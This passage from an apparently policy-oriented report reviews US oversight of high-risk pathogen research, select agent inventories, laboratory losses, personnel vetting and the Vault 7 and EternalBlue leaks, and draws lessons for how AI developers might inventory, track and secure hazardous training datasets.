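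In May 2024 the White House merged the policies into one that covered more agents and would take effect a year later. NIH published its plan for running the new system in January 2025. The plan kept the sequence of researcher, committee and funder, and would also have required institutions to assess active grants. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. NIH withdrew its plan two days later. In its *Implementation Update*, NIH told everyone it funded to check their own projects for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful, so the interim system again relied on self-review.

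The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It drops the list of agents and applies to any pathogen or biological toxin, but its list of seven effects is almost the same as before. Under the old rules, those effects triggered a review. Now the government will not fund research that seeks one of them, or has a substantial risk of causing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. A new national body must first review research that only might have such an effect.

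Scientists still make the first judgement, but they now have to put it in writing, and an official at their institution must certify the application. The national body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be ineligible for life-science money for up to five years.

Much of the new system was not yet running in early December 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the national body. Their deadline for publishing guidance for institutions is 17 November in one part of the policy, but 180 days, or mid-January 2027, in its introduction. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance yet. Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until it does, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

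ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness agency, presents the policy as replacing "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single clear standard. Many scientists disagree that it is clear. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the policy's broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks.

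### How many projects the reviews caught

The 2017 framework led to three reviews in its first five years. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that count from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. NIH had referred all three proposals, and two led to awards for work that would make a pathogen more transmissible.

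GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that nobody could tell whether three was the right number of proposals. It could be, because few laboratories do this kind of work, but agencies had to refer proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, and HHS had never explained what that phrase meant. GAO concluded that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. In the same month, the biosecurity advisory board complained that reviewers could overlook some research because the definition required a pathogen to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* describes the board's proposal to also cover moderately transmissible pathogens, such as the virus that causes COVID-19.

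GAO recommended that HHS set a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and be more open about who does the reviews. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), HHS had done neither by December 2025, although by then HHS and other departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on pathogen research over a decade. HHS tells other parts of the government, but not the public, how many higher-risk projects it supports, so outsiders can't work out how often institutional committees classified a project as DURC or how often they cleared one.

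The count was much higher under the executive order. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies not directly connected to making a pathogen more dangerous. This count isn't directly comparable with the earlier three, because the order covered many more pathogens. Still, one country's research produced three cases in five years under one vague definition and 40 within months under another.

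### Broken rules and missing rules

Some of the best-known controversies involved a broken rule, but more of them involved research that no rule covered.

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, had agreed to stop and tell NIH immediately if any of the altered bat coronaviruses in its project grew much better than the original. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of these viruses had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly. EcoHealth had also not submitted a progress report due in 2019 until August 2021. It maintained that it had given NIH the data in 2018. In January 2025 HHS barred it from federal funding for five years. The rule at issue was a condition of one grant. NIH had decided beforehand that the 2017 framework didn't apply, because nobody had shown that these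 bat viruses could infect people.

Boston University's case is harder to classify. In October 2022 its researchers posted a paper on a hybrid virus, the original COVID-19 strain with Omicron's spike protein. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, which were bred to be very vulnerable to the virus, while Omicron killed none. Officials at the NIH institute that supported the laboratory said they should have heard about the experiment in advance. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and that NIH money had only helped to develop the methods. It added that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and that the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain, which killed all the mice.

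Both sides had a reasonable argument, because the answer depends on which virus you compare the hybrid with. The DURC policy didn't apply, since the COVID-19 virus wasn't one of its 15 agents. The select agent rules didn't apply either, because they covered hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses but not a hybrid of two COVID-19 variants. HHS officials told GAO that listing the COVID-19 virus itself as a select agent would have slowed the pandemic response by burdening diagnostic laboratories and hospitals with reports and inspections.

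Researchers at the University of Alberta built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature, from DNA ordered by mail and published the work in 2018. The American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals funded it to develop a vaccine. No US rule applied, because the work was done in Canada with private money and horsepox wasn't on the list of agents covered by US policy. The 2026 policy includes the recreation of extinct agents among its seven effects, but it would not stop a company from doing the same work with its own money.

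The reach of US policy has consistently depended on federal funding. Institutions that take federal life-science funding must now report privately funded work of this kind to their main funder every year, while the 2026 policy only "strongly encourages" everyone else to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping such research everywhere would take a new statute. NIH (2026) has drafted a biosafety policy that would cover many more kinds of laboratory work, but still only at institutions NIH supports. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in rules for screening DNA orders.

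Stiffer penalties might have changed EcoHealth's behaviour, but they would have made no difference to the horsepox project and probably none at Boston University. For AI developers, who don't depend on research grants, the scope of a rule matters more than its penalties.

### AI developers as their own reviewers

The 2026 policy places almost no restrictions on AI developers. It covers plans to make a computer-designed pathogen, but it does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology rather than withhold funding. A company could assemble measurements of what makes viruses spread and train a model on them without having to consult anyone.

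Some developers look for hazards anyway. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, such as adapting H5N1 to spread between people. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that no US law required the company to build the classifier that detected these cases or to publish its findings. Developers of specialised biology models often skip even basic safety assessments before release, according to researchers cited by Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

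In these cases Anthropic was doing the job of a DURC committee for scientists it had never met. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that judging whether such work belongs to a weapons programme requires knowing the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations and the source of the money. A university committee knows most of this about a colleague, but a company reading a chat log may know none of it. In a 30-day sweep, Anthropic also found about 35 biological research efforts linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It said that most were ordinary civilian science but did not say how many were worrying, and outsiders can't check how it sorted them.

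GAO judges oversight by the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, independence, transparency and the authority to enforce. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the worst-case tests of gpt-oss, can see everything and probably has the expertise. But it is part of OpenAI, advises the company's leaders instead of overruling them, and publishes only what OpenAI chooses. A university's DURC committee was not independent either, but a federal agency had to approve its plans.

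A scientist who flags a project risks delay, extra work and perhaps losing the grant, and so is tempted not to flag it. A developer that filters training data has the opposite incentive, to flag too much, because false positives do it little harm. A rule that imposed storage duties on whatever the filter removed would reverse the developer's incentive. The easiest way to reduce those duties would be to raise the filter's threshold, which would leave more hazardous text in the training data and could make models more dangerous. The duties should therefore depend on a definition that someone other than the developer writes, so that changing the filter doesn't change them.

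Random audits of "no" answers are the most useful idea in the 2026 policy, but they would work only for decisions about whole datasets. In the earlier example of a billion documents, the filter missed 10,000 hazardous ones, about 1 in 100,000 of those it left in the training data. An auditor would need to read about 300,000 random documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A company probably has at most a few thousand datasets, though, so an auditor could examine a quarter of the ones it had declared harmless. The policy allows the national body to audit "up to" 25% but does not require it to audit any.

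### Four principles and a Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues draw four principles from the history of research oversight. The first is that rules should be objective enough that two people would classify the same data the same way. They object, as GAO did, to the phrase "reasonably anticipated". The second is that a neutral arbiter should enforce the rules, one that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. NIH has often overseen research that it also funds.

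The third principle is a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a clear way to appeal. NIH's committees for human genetic data are a cautionary example, because they can take months to decide who may see the data. Scientists complain that some refusals look arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The fourth principle is that rules should cover everyone, including companies that take no government money.

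Neither the 2014 policy nor its 2026 replacement does well by these standards:

| Principle | 2014 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Objective rules | A fixed list of agents, then a prediction of effects | No list, and a prediction of effects for any pathogen |
| Neutral arbiter | The institution's committee, then the funder | The same, plus a national body set up by the funders, which can only recommend |
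| Deadlines and appeals | Deadlines for the plan, appeals only within the institution | A 90-day target for the national body, no appeal mentioned |
| Private work | Only at institutions with federal life-science money | The same, with encouragement for others |

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. The lead scientist would classify the data first, ideally with a simple tool from the board, and an institutional or regional committee would review that classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. If Congress is slow, NIH could issue a first version for its own grantees, as it did with early safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues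 consider this second best, and it would have almost no effect on AI developers.

The proposal calls "end-to-end self-regulation" inappropriate for this risk. It would still have the data's creator make the first classification, but outsiders would take part in the later steps. This would suit AI developers too, since nobody else can open all their files. They would need a different board, however, because the proposed one would deal only with new pathogen data. That board would need rules for answer keys, software flaws and sorted web text, and few people outside the companies have worked with such collections.

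### The case for leaving it to insiders

The usual argument for self-review is that institutions know their own work best. The government explained the 2014 policy by saying that institutions are "most familiar with the life sciences research conducted in their facilities" (Federal Register, 2014). The same is true of AI developers. Chen and colleagues knew how their filter worked and which kinds of document it confused, and an official would need weeks to learn as much.

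The other arguments for self-classification are speed and academic freedom. An in-house committee can meet the following week, and it has no political reason to dislike a field. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that self-regulation protects academic autonomy and limits political interference. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the 2026 policy is intended to discourage all research connected with infectious disease.

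The 2025 pause is the best evidence for self-review, because the government chose which projects to stop and included tuberculosis and antibody studies. Some of those projects have now been on hold for more than a year. Central review stopped a good deal of safe work, although self-review probably missed some dangerous work. Both relied on vague definitions, so clearer definitions may matter more than who does the review.

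These arguments are weaker for stored data than for experiments. Academic freedom is barely relevant when a company has no plans to publish the dataset. Delay also does much less harm. A paused experiment can lose its staff, animals and funding, but a developer waiting for a ruling on a filtered-out corpus can leave it encrypted and carry on working. Answer keys and classifier examples are in regular use, so they would need a quick decision. A rule could let the developer's own classification stand if the regulator missed its deadline.

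## Keeping an inventory

Classifying a dataset correctly does little good if the developer loses track of it. Laboratories that hold select agents have had to keep written inventories since 2003. Some of the worst failures at biological laboratories came from freezers whose contents didn't match the written records.

### What a registered laboratory records

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 73.17 Records* requires an "accurate, current inventory" of each select agent in long-term storage, such as a freezer that keeps it viable for future use. The laboratory must record the agent's name and strain, how many vials it acquired, when and from whom, and which building, room and freezer hold them. Anyone who takes out a vial must log who they are, why they need it and when they return it. The laboratory must also list the people with approved access, record each entry to the area, explain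 any discrepancy in writing and keep all these records for three years. The agriculture department's version, eCFR's *§ 121.17 Records*, uses the same wording.

The rules for toxins are stricter. A laboratory has to record how much it has left and how much each user took, and Federal Select Agent Program guidance applies this to any quantity.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* recommends internal audits and a written policy that names the people responsible for the inventory. If staff rarely open a box, they can count its contents once, seal it with tamper-proof tape and check only the seal in later audits. Inspectors can still have any box opened and count its vials. They use the program's checklist, which repeats the regulation line by line, with a "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each. The security rules also require a complete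 audit of the affected stocks whenever a laboratory moves a collection, a lead scientist arrives or leaves, or something goes missing.

### Stocks that didn't match the records

In January 2009 a spot check at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), in Maryland, found 20 vials of a virus in a box that should have held 16. In early February the institute's commander halted most work with select agents and told staff that there were probably more unrecorded vials. Over about four months, staff searched 335 freezers and refrigerators and found 9,220 vials that were not in the database, in a collection of about 70,000 items. Many had belonged to scientists who had since left, and some samples dated from the Korean War. The institute destroyed about half of the vials and added the rest to its records.

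The 9,220 vials were extra stock that was not on the inventory. An inventory can reveal the loss of an item only if it lists that item, so the institute could not have noticed if someone had taken one of the vials.

On 1 July 2014, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff clearing out a laboratory on NIH's Bethesda campus found 12 cardboard boxes in a shared cold-storage room. The boxes held 327 vials, apparently from between 1946 and 1964. Six were labeled as smallpox, and the CDC later grew live virus from two of them. International agreement allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to hold smallpox virus, and governments have argued for decades about whether even those should keep it. The FDA had taken over the Bethesda laboratory in 1972, so the boxes had sat there through more than a decade of select agent rules. The people who shared the room each had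 their own freezers to account for. NIH then searched the rest of its campus and found several more forgotten select agents and toxins.

During a routine stock-take in January 2014, staff at the Institut Pasteur in Paris could not find 2,349 tubes containing fragments of the SARS virus. The institute announced the loss in April, after France's medicines safety agency had inspected the laboratory. It said the fragments could not infect anyone, so the danger was negligible. But nobody could say when the tubes had disappeared, because a stock-take shows only that something has gone missing since the previous one.

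### Losses and discoveries since 2003

Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts to the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024. One laboratory found its missing material after the programme had told the FBI about the loss. The other eight losses were record-keeping problems, such as a scientist using up or destroying a vial without updating the inventory. The programme also told the FBI about two discoveries of material that was outside a registered space or not on the inventory. It referred one laboratory to agriculture department investigators for breaking the inventory and records rules.

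If nearly every alarm turns out to be a clerical error, investigators may start to assume that each new one is too. The programme can report every loss to the FBI because there are only nine a year. AI developers copy, move and delete files constantly, so an inventory that treated every mismatch as a possible theft would soon overwhelm the people checking it.

The government still has no form for reporting the discovery of a select agent that an institution is not registered to hold. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) reports at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. Many of the samples came from studies by people who had left without handing them over. Others had labels with obsolete pathogen names, or sat in laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the rules existed. People have often reported these discoveries on the form for thefts, losses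 and releases, whose questions do not fit them.

The companion health department proposal in the Federal Register would define a loss as the inability to account for an agent that the holder knows it has, and a discovery as finding one that the holder didn't know about. A new Form 6 would cover discoveries. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) summarises the Federal Register notice of 8 September 2026, which asked for comments on the form by 9 November. The notice repeats the figure of "at least 100" from more than two years earlier, so nobody seems to have kept a running count. It estimates the annual paperwork for the whole programme at 8,919 hours, 5,416 more than before, partly because earlier estimates were too low.

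Holding an unregistered biological agent is a violation, so a scientist who reports finding one in an old box is also reporting their own institution. Any inventory rule for hazardous datasets would face the same difficulty, because a developer's first thorough search would almost certainly find copies that should already have been listed.

Institutions mostly look for such material by asking people. Kansas State University's *Support research safety* (2026) asks researchers to review their inventories and report any use of a listed toxin by 1 July. This works for toxins in use, but it would not have found the smallpox vials, because the people who packed them had left long before.

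Federal advice now goes beyond the select agent list. ASPR's *Guidance on the Inventory of Biological Material* (2024) recommends much the same record-keeping for infectious agents and toxins generally. This is sensible because a search limited to listed items can miss any that are mislabelled, but the advice isn't binding.

### Why data is harder to count

Counting vials works poorly for organisms because they grow. Someone can take a trace from a vial, put the vial back and grow as much as they want, and the next count will still match the records. The FBI traced the anthrax in the 2001 letters to a flask at USAMRIID that was on the institute's books and still there, though a National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this link. Toxins don't reproduce, so if a laboratory has 40 milligrams left and should have 50, 10 are unaccounted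 for. That is probably why the rules track toxins by weight.

Like bacteria, data can be multiplied, but growing bacteria takes equipment and skill, while anyone who can open a file can usually copy it perfectly in seconds. Reading or copying a file doesn't change its hash, so checking the hash won't show whether either has happened.

Forgotten data is easier to find than forgotten vials. At USAMRIID, people had to open every freezer and read every label. A developer can have a program read its storage and compare each file with a list of known hazardous ones. Reading 100 petabytes at 100 gigabytes per second would take about 12 days, and the program could run in the background every few months. The search would miss laptops, disconnected drives and anything held by another company, but it would cover far more than a survey of staff.

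Copying is the worse weakness for data, and an inventory can't fix it, so developers have to rely on access controls and logs to detect theft. A developer can still use an inventory to find the places it needs to guard. Protecting the official copy won't prevent theft if a thief can take an old one from a departed engineer's folder.

### What a dataset inventory could contain

No AI developer has published an inventory of its hazardous datasets. The select agent records and their failures suggest what one would need:

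| Field | Example for a filtered-out corpus | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | Two named employees | Collections that outlast the people who made them |
| Purpose | "Testing new versions of the biology filter" | Data that staff keep because nobody thought to delete it |
| Hazard tier | The level for its most hazardous extractable part | Staff moving or sharing data without knowing what it is |
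| Fingerprints | A hash of every document | Renamed or mislabelled copies |
| Locations | Each storage system, including backups | Copies in shared or forgotten places |
| Copies and derivatives | Samples, classifiers, embeddings, fine-tuned models | A list that covers the original but nothing made from it |
| Expiry date | One year after creation, unless the owner renews it | Storage that continues by default |

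A team mailing list would be a poor owner for a dataset. Everyone shared responsibility for the contents of the cold room in Bethesda, and nobody dealt with them. The select agent rule on departing scientists would also work well for datasets. When an owner resigns or changes teams, the company would check everything under their name before closing their account and assign it to someone else.

A dataset's hazard tier has to be in the system that people use to move or dispose of data. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* describes sales of used laboratory equipment in which this kind of information was missing. From 2022 through 2025 the US health and agriculture departments sold 1,316 pieces. Nine were subject to export controls, but the departments didn't tell the agency that manages the sales. According to GAO, the health department's policy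 didn't mention this duty, and the sales agency's database had no field for the information. GAO investigators using false identities obtained four pieces that experts considered a biosecurity risk. Similarly, if an AI developer keeps its hazard tiers in a separate spreadsheet, an engineer who copies a folder to cheaper storage will probably never see them.

The expiry date makes deletion the default, so someone has to give a reason for keeping a dataset instead of having to remember to delete it. The owner should have to say who used the data in the past year, because a reminder that takes one click to dismiss would achieve little.

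The developer should log derivatives automatically, since people forget. Whenever a program read a registered dataset, the system would record what it wrote and give the output the same tier. That would put many harmless files on the list, such as average test scores. The owner could lower their tier in bulk, and forgetting to do so would cause only some inconvenience. If the default were "harmless", forgetting to raise the tier would leave a fine-tuned model off the list.

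### Searching for unregistered copies

A file's hash matches only exact copies, so it no longer matches once someone converts the file to another format or merges it with others. The developer should therefore also hash each document in the file separately, after stripping out formatting. A copy of the corpus split across a thousand new files would then still match.

To find edited copies, the developer could use MinHash, which developers already use to remove near-duplicates from training data. A program splits a document into every run of, for example, five consecutive words, hashes each run and keeps only the smallest value. It repeats this with 128 hash functions, which gives each document 128 numbers. For any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same number equals their overlap, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both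 together. If 102 of the 128 numbers match, the overlap is about 80%, with a typical error of 3 or 4 percentage points. MinHash would find a copy that had lost a few paragraphs, but not a translation, a summary or a model trained on the text, so the developer depends on its log for those.

The list of hashes is itself sensitive. Anthropic can safely publish hashes of its reports on software flaws because nobody else has the files. But if a developer published hashes of documents that a filter removed from a public web crawl, anyone with the same crawl could hash every page, compare the results with the list, and learn which pages the developer considered hazardous. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into every hash, so that only someone with the key can compute a match. The inventory as a whole also needs protection, because a thief could use it to learn what to look for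 and where.

The developer can estimate how many copies its searches have missed by applying a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose an automated scan finds 40 copies of registered datasets and a staff survey finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The survey found 24 of the scan's 40 copies, or 60%. If its 30 copies are also 60% of all copies, there are 50 in total. The two searches found 46 different copies, so about four are still missing. The estimate assumes that the searches miss copies independently. Both are likely to miss an old drive in a desk drawer, so the true number of missing copies is probably higher.

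### Following one corpus

In the earlier example, a hypothetical developer's filter removed 1.09 million documents from a crawl of a billion. At five kilobytes per document, the crawl takes up about five terabytes and the removed documents about 5.5 gigabytes. The developer wants one inventory entry, for the removed documents.

The inventory also needs an entry for the table of scores that the classifier produces before developers remove the hazardous documents. The table has a billion rows, each containing a document number and a score. Anyone with both the table and the crawl can use the scores to find the hazardous documents. But the table contains no text, so a search for hazardous text would miss it, and the data team may copy it into charts and reports without considering the risk.

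The filtering run writes the removed documents to a folder, which an engineer registers with an owner, a tier and an expiry date one year away. By then there may already be other versions. Developers try several classifiers and thresholds before settling on one, as Chen and colleagues did, and any trial on real data can leave its own folder of removed documents. If a run crashes and someone restarts it, the partial output may remain. These leftovers have names like "test 3" and nobody thinks of them as datasets, so they can go unregistered. The developer can avoid the problem by letting filtering jobs write only to a storage area that registers everything automatically.

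Next, the team draws 20,000 removed documents and 20,000 ordinary ones to train a better classifier. It shuffles them, adds labels and saves them in a new format. The new file's hash matches nothing in the inventory, though hashes of individual documents would flag the 20,000 removed ones. The labels make the sample more useful to a thief than the same number of documents from the original folder. The inventory should also include the new classifier, since it can pick hazardous pages out of any future crawl.

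Unnoticed errors in the inventory are most likely to involve backups. Backup software usually copies whole storage systems without recording which datasets they contain. Many companies also make their backups unalterable for a fixed period to protect them from ransomware, so staff can't remove a single folder. If a company keeps each yearly backup for seven years, a complete copy of a dataset can remain for up to seven years after its owner deletes it on its expiry date and marks the entry closed. The company could exclude the controlled storage area from its general backups and back it up separately for a shorter period. Otherwise, the dataset's expiry date in the inventory should be the date when the last backup containing it expires.

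Finally, the team disagrees about how to label 5,000 documents and sends them to biologists at an outside firm. The firm loads them into its own software, backs them up on its own schedule and perhaps passes some to freelancers. The developer can't scan any of those machines, so its inventory records only the transfer and, a month later, the firm's assurance that it has deleted everything. The developer could add a few invented documents with unique phrases to the batch, which would help it identify the source of a leak, but only after the text had leaked.

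The select agent rules handle transfers better, because the recipient has to be registered too. Both parties keep a record, and an inspector can compare the two. A developer could write the same duty into its contracts with outside firms, requiring each firm to keep its own inventory, list every subcontractor and backup, and let the developer or an auditor check. A small labelling company might refuse or charge much more. The developer could then have the biologists label the documents on the developer's own systems, so that no copy is sent out.

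## Controlling access and storage

An accurate inventory shows a developer where its hazardous data is, but an employee with permission to open a file can still copy it. The developer can choose carefully who gets that permission and limit what those people can do with the data. The US government has tried both with pathogens and with its own hacking tools, and some of its worst losses involved people it had cleared.

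### The FBI records check

The Code of Federal Regulations bars people from accessing select agents without government approval. It defines access broadly, as having an agent or being able to get hold of one, so a technician with the freezer key needs approval even if they never open the freezer. For data, the same definition would cover every system administrator who could give themselves permission to read a folder, and there may be many more such administrators than people who use the data.

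A group within the FBI searches electronic records for anything that makes an applicant a "restricted person" under federal law. The grounds include:

- an indictment or conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- illegal drug use
- being in the country unlawfully
- a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- commitment to a mental institution
- membership of a terrorist organisation
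- citizenship of a country that the US designates as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident

The government can also refuse people whom its agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had received a legal ruling about their mental state. Four appealed and all lost. Refusals have stayed between 10 and 30 a year since 2015. The refusal rate may be low because the check deters unsuitable people from applying, or because few scientists meet the grounds for refusal.

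Laboratories with Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous group, must also judge whether a person is suitable. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests a "whole person" assessment that includes references, work history, an interview and minor offences that the FBI check does not cover. Some employers add credit checks or drug tests. After approval, staff must report incidents that might affect their own or a colleague's fitness for the work, and everyone attends a yearly briefing on insider threats. Anyone who works unescorted with smallpox virus also needs a Top Secret clearance.

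The Federal Select Agent Program designed these assessments to address several kinds of insider, including infiltrators who pose as researchers and genuine researchers who give in to coercion. The records check is weak against both, because a foreign intelligence service would send someone with a clean record and coercion may begin years after the check.

### The anthrax letters

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) attributes the 2001 anthrax letters to a trusted insider, Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute, USAMRIID, since 1980. Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had prepared and looked after. They examined everyone who could have reached the flask in the weeks before the mailings and ruled out all of them except Ivins. They also pointed to the unusual hours he had spent in the laboratory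 just before each mailing. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) explains why a National Research Council panel doubted the link to the flask. The panel agreed that the spores in the letters and the flask were genetically similar, but thought that investigators hadn't fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently elsewhere. The spores in the letters also didn't come straight from the flask, because someone must have grown at least one new batch. The panel took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. Its chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated".

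If the Justice Department was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, it is unclear whether today's checks would have stopped him. Congress created the FBI records check after the letters, and Ivins presumably passed it, since he kept his access to anthrax until November 2007. CBS News reports that the Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, and didn't require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

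A court-ordered panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, later concluded that Ivins's long history of mental illness should have ruled out a clearance. Its chair, Gregory Saathoff, said it would have done so "had this been known", according to Good Morning America. Ivins had left the illness off his medical forms, and officials didn't follow up on his troubling behaviour, The Washington Times (2011) reported. Tier 1 laboratories now ask colleagues to report such behaviour, which might have helped in his case. A rule that took away access from anyone who admitted to psychiatric treatment would probably backfire, because it would penalise honesty and almost everyone it excluded would be harmless.

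Even a good assessment would struggle to find one dangerous person among thousands. Suppose that one of the 8,902 people with approval intended to misuse an agent, and that interviews would catch four out of five such people but wrongly flag 2% of everyone else. Interviewing everyone would flag about 178 innocent scientists and have a one in five chance of missing the dangerous one.

Vetting can remove people with a disqualifying record, and it gives colleagues a reason to speak up. It can't uncover a plan that someone has told nobody about, or stop an outsider from using an employee's stolen password. It is still worth doing at AI developers for the few people who can open the most hazardous data. Congress would probably have to give companies access to FBI checks, as it has for nuclear plants. Congress should be wary of copying the citizenship rule, which would bar an Iranian engineer on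 a work visa but not an American in debt to a foreign government. Even with these checks, developers should design their storage on the assumption that an approved person may try to steal the data.

### The CIA's stolen hacking tools

The CIA lost its hacking tools to someone it had vetted. WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which Senator Ron Wyden released in redacted form in 2020, describes the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history and concludes that an employee took the material in spring 2016. The task force could only estimate the amount taken, at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the CIA didn't monitor what users did on the network.

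Programmers at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence built cyber weapons on a network called DevLAN. Most of the sensitive weapons weren't in separate compartments, so someone who needed one could see many others. Users shared administrator passwords. The network had no effective controls on portable drives, and old data stayed open to users indefinitely. Select agent rules, by contrast, forbid people to share a password or keycard that gives access to a pathogen.

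The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force admitted that if the thief had given the data to a foreign government instead, the agency might still not have known.

The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have a folder called Gold, which held the final versions of the tools. The folder was better protected, and WikiLeaks had published older material even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. Gold was also several terabytes, which made it harder to copy out. Few hazardous datasets are large enough for their size to protect them.

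DevLAN had passed its official certification and complied with every agency requirement of the time. The CIA had secured its main office network much earlier, but it largely left the security of specialised systems to their owners, and no single officer was responsible for all of them. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake if its security team looked after email and laptops and left the research clusters to the researchers.

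In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former programmer at the center, of the theft, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. According to prosecutors, after Schulte's managers took away some of his administrator privileges, he secretly restored them, copied the backups, returned the system to its earlier state and deleted log files. Access controls therefore don't protect against an administrator who can switch them off.

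### The NSA's tools in other hands

The task force also criticised the CIA center for having no plan to limit the damage if its tools leaked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, had a similar loss at about the same time, and its leaked tools did much more harm.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many users hadn't installed it. In May, attackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. It spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June,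 Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which did about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

The public doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. In the month the group appeared, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking classified files home for about two decades. Prosecutors never charged Martin with giving the files to anyone.

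Anthropic's list of unfixed software flaws is the closest thing to these collections that an AI developer is known to hold. Anthropic can prepare for a theft much more easily than the NSA could, because it wants the flaws fixed, while the NSA had a reason to keep EternalBlue secret. Anthropic could have a report on every confirmed flaw ready to send to the software's maintainers within hours of a breach. The benefit would be limited, because maintainers already have thousands of Anthropic's reports waiting and, as WannaCry showed, users can take months to install a patch.

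### Exposures at AI companies and their suppliers

There is no public record of anyone stealing a hazardous dataset from an AI developer, but other data has leaked, often through suppliers. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to create training data, confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

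The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting programs to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how hackers published two poisoned versions of it in late March, which stole passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Lapsus$, a gang known for extortion, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, mostly video interviews and identity documents, along with source code and a user database. The Record reported the gang's claim as hundreds of gigabytes.

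Meta paused its work with Mercor and OpenAI began an investigation. It is unconfirmed whether the hackers got any customer's datasets, and no report mentions hazardous material. But an AI developer that wanted unpublished laboratory protocols might well get them from a company like Mercor, which would then have a copy.

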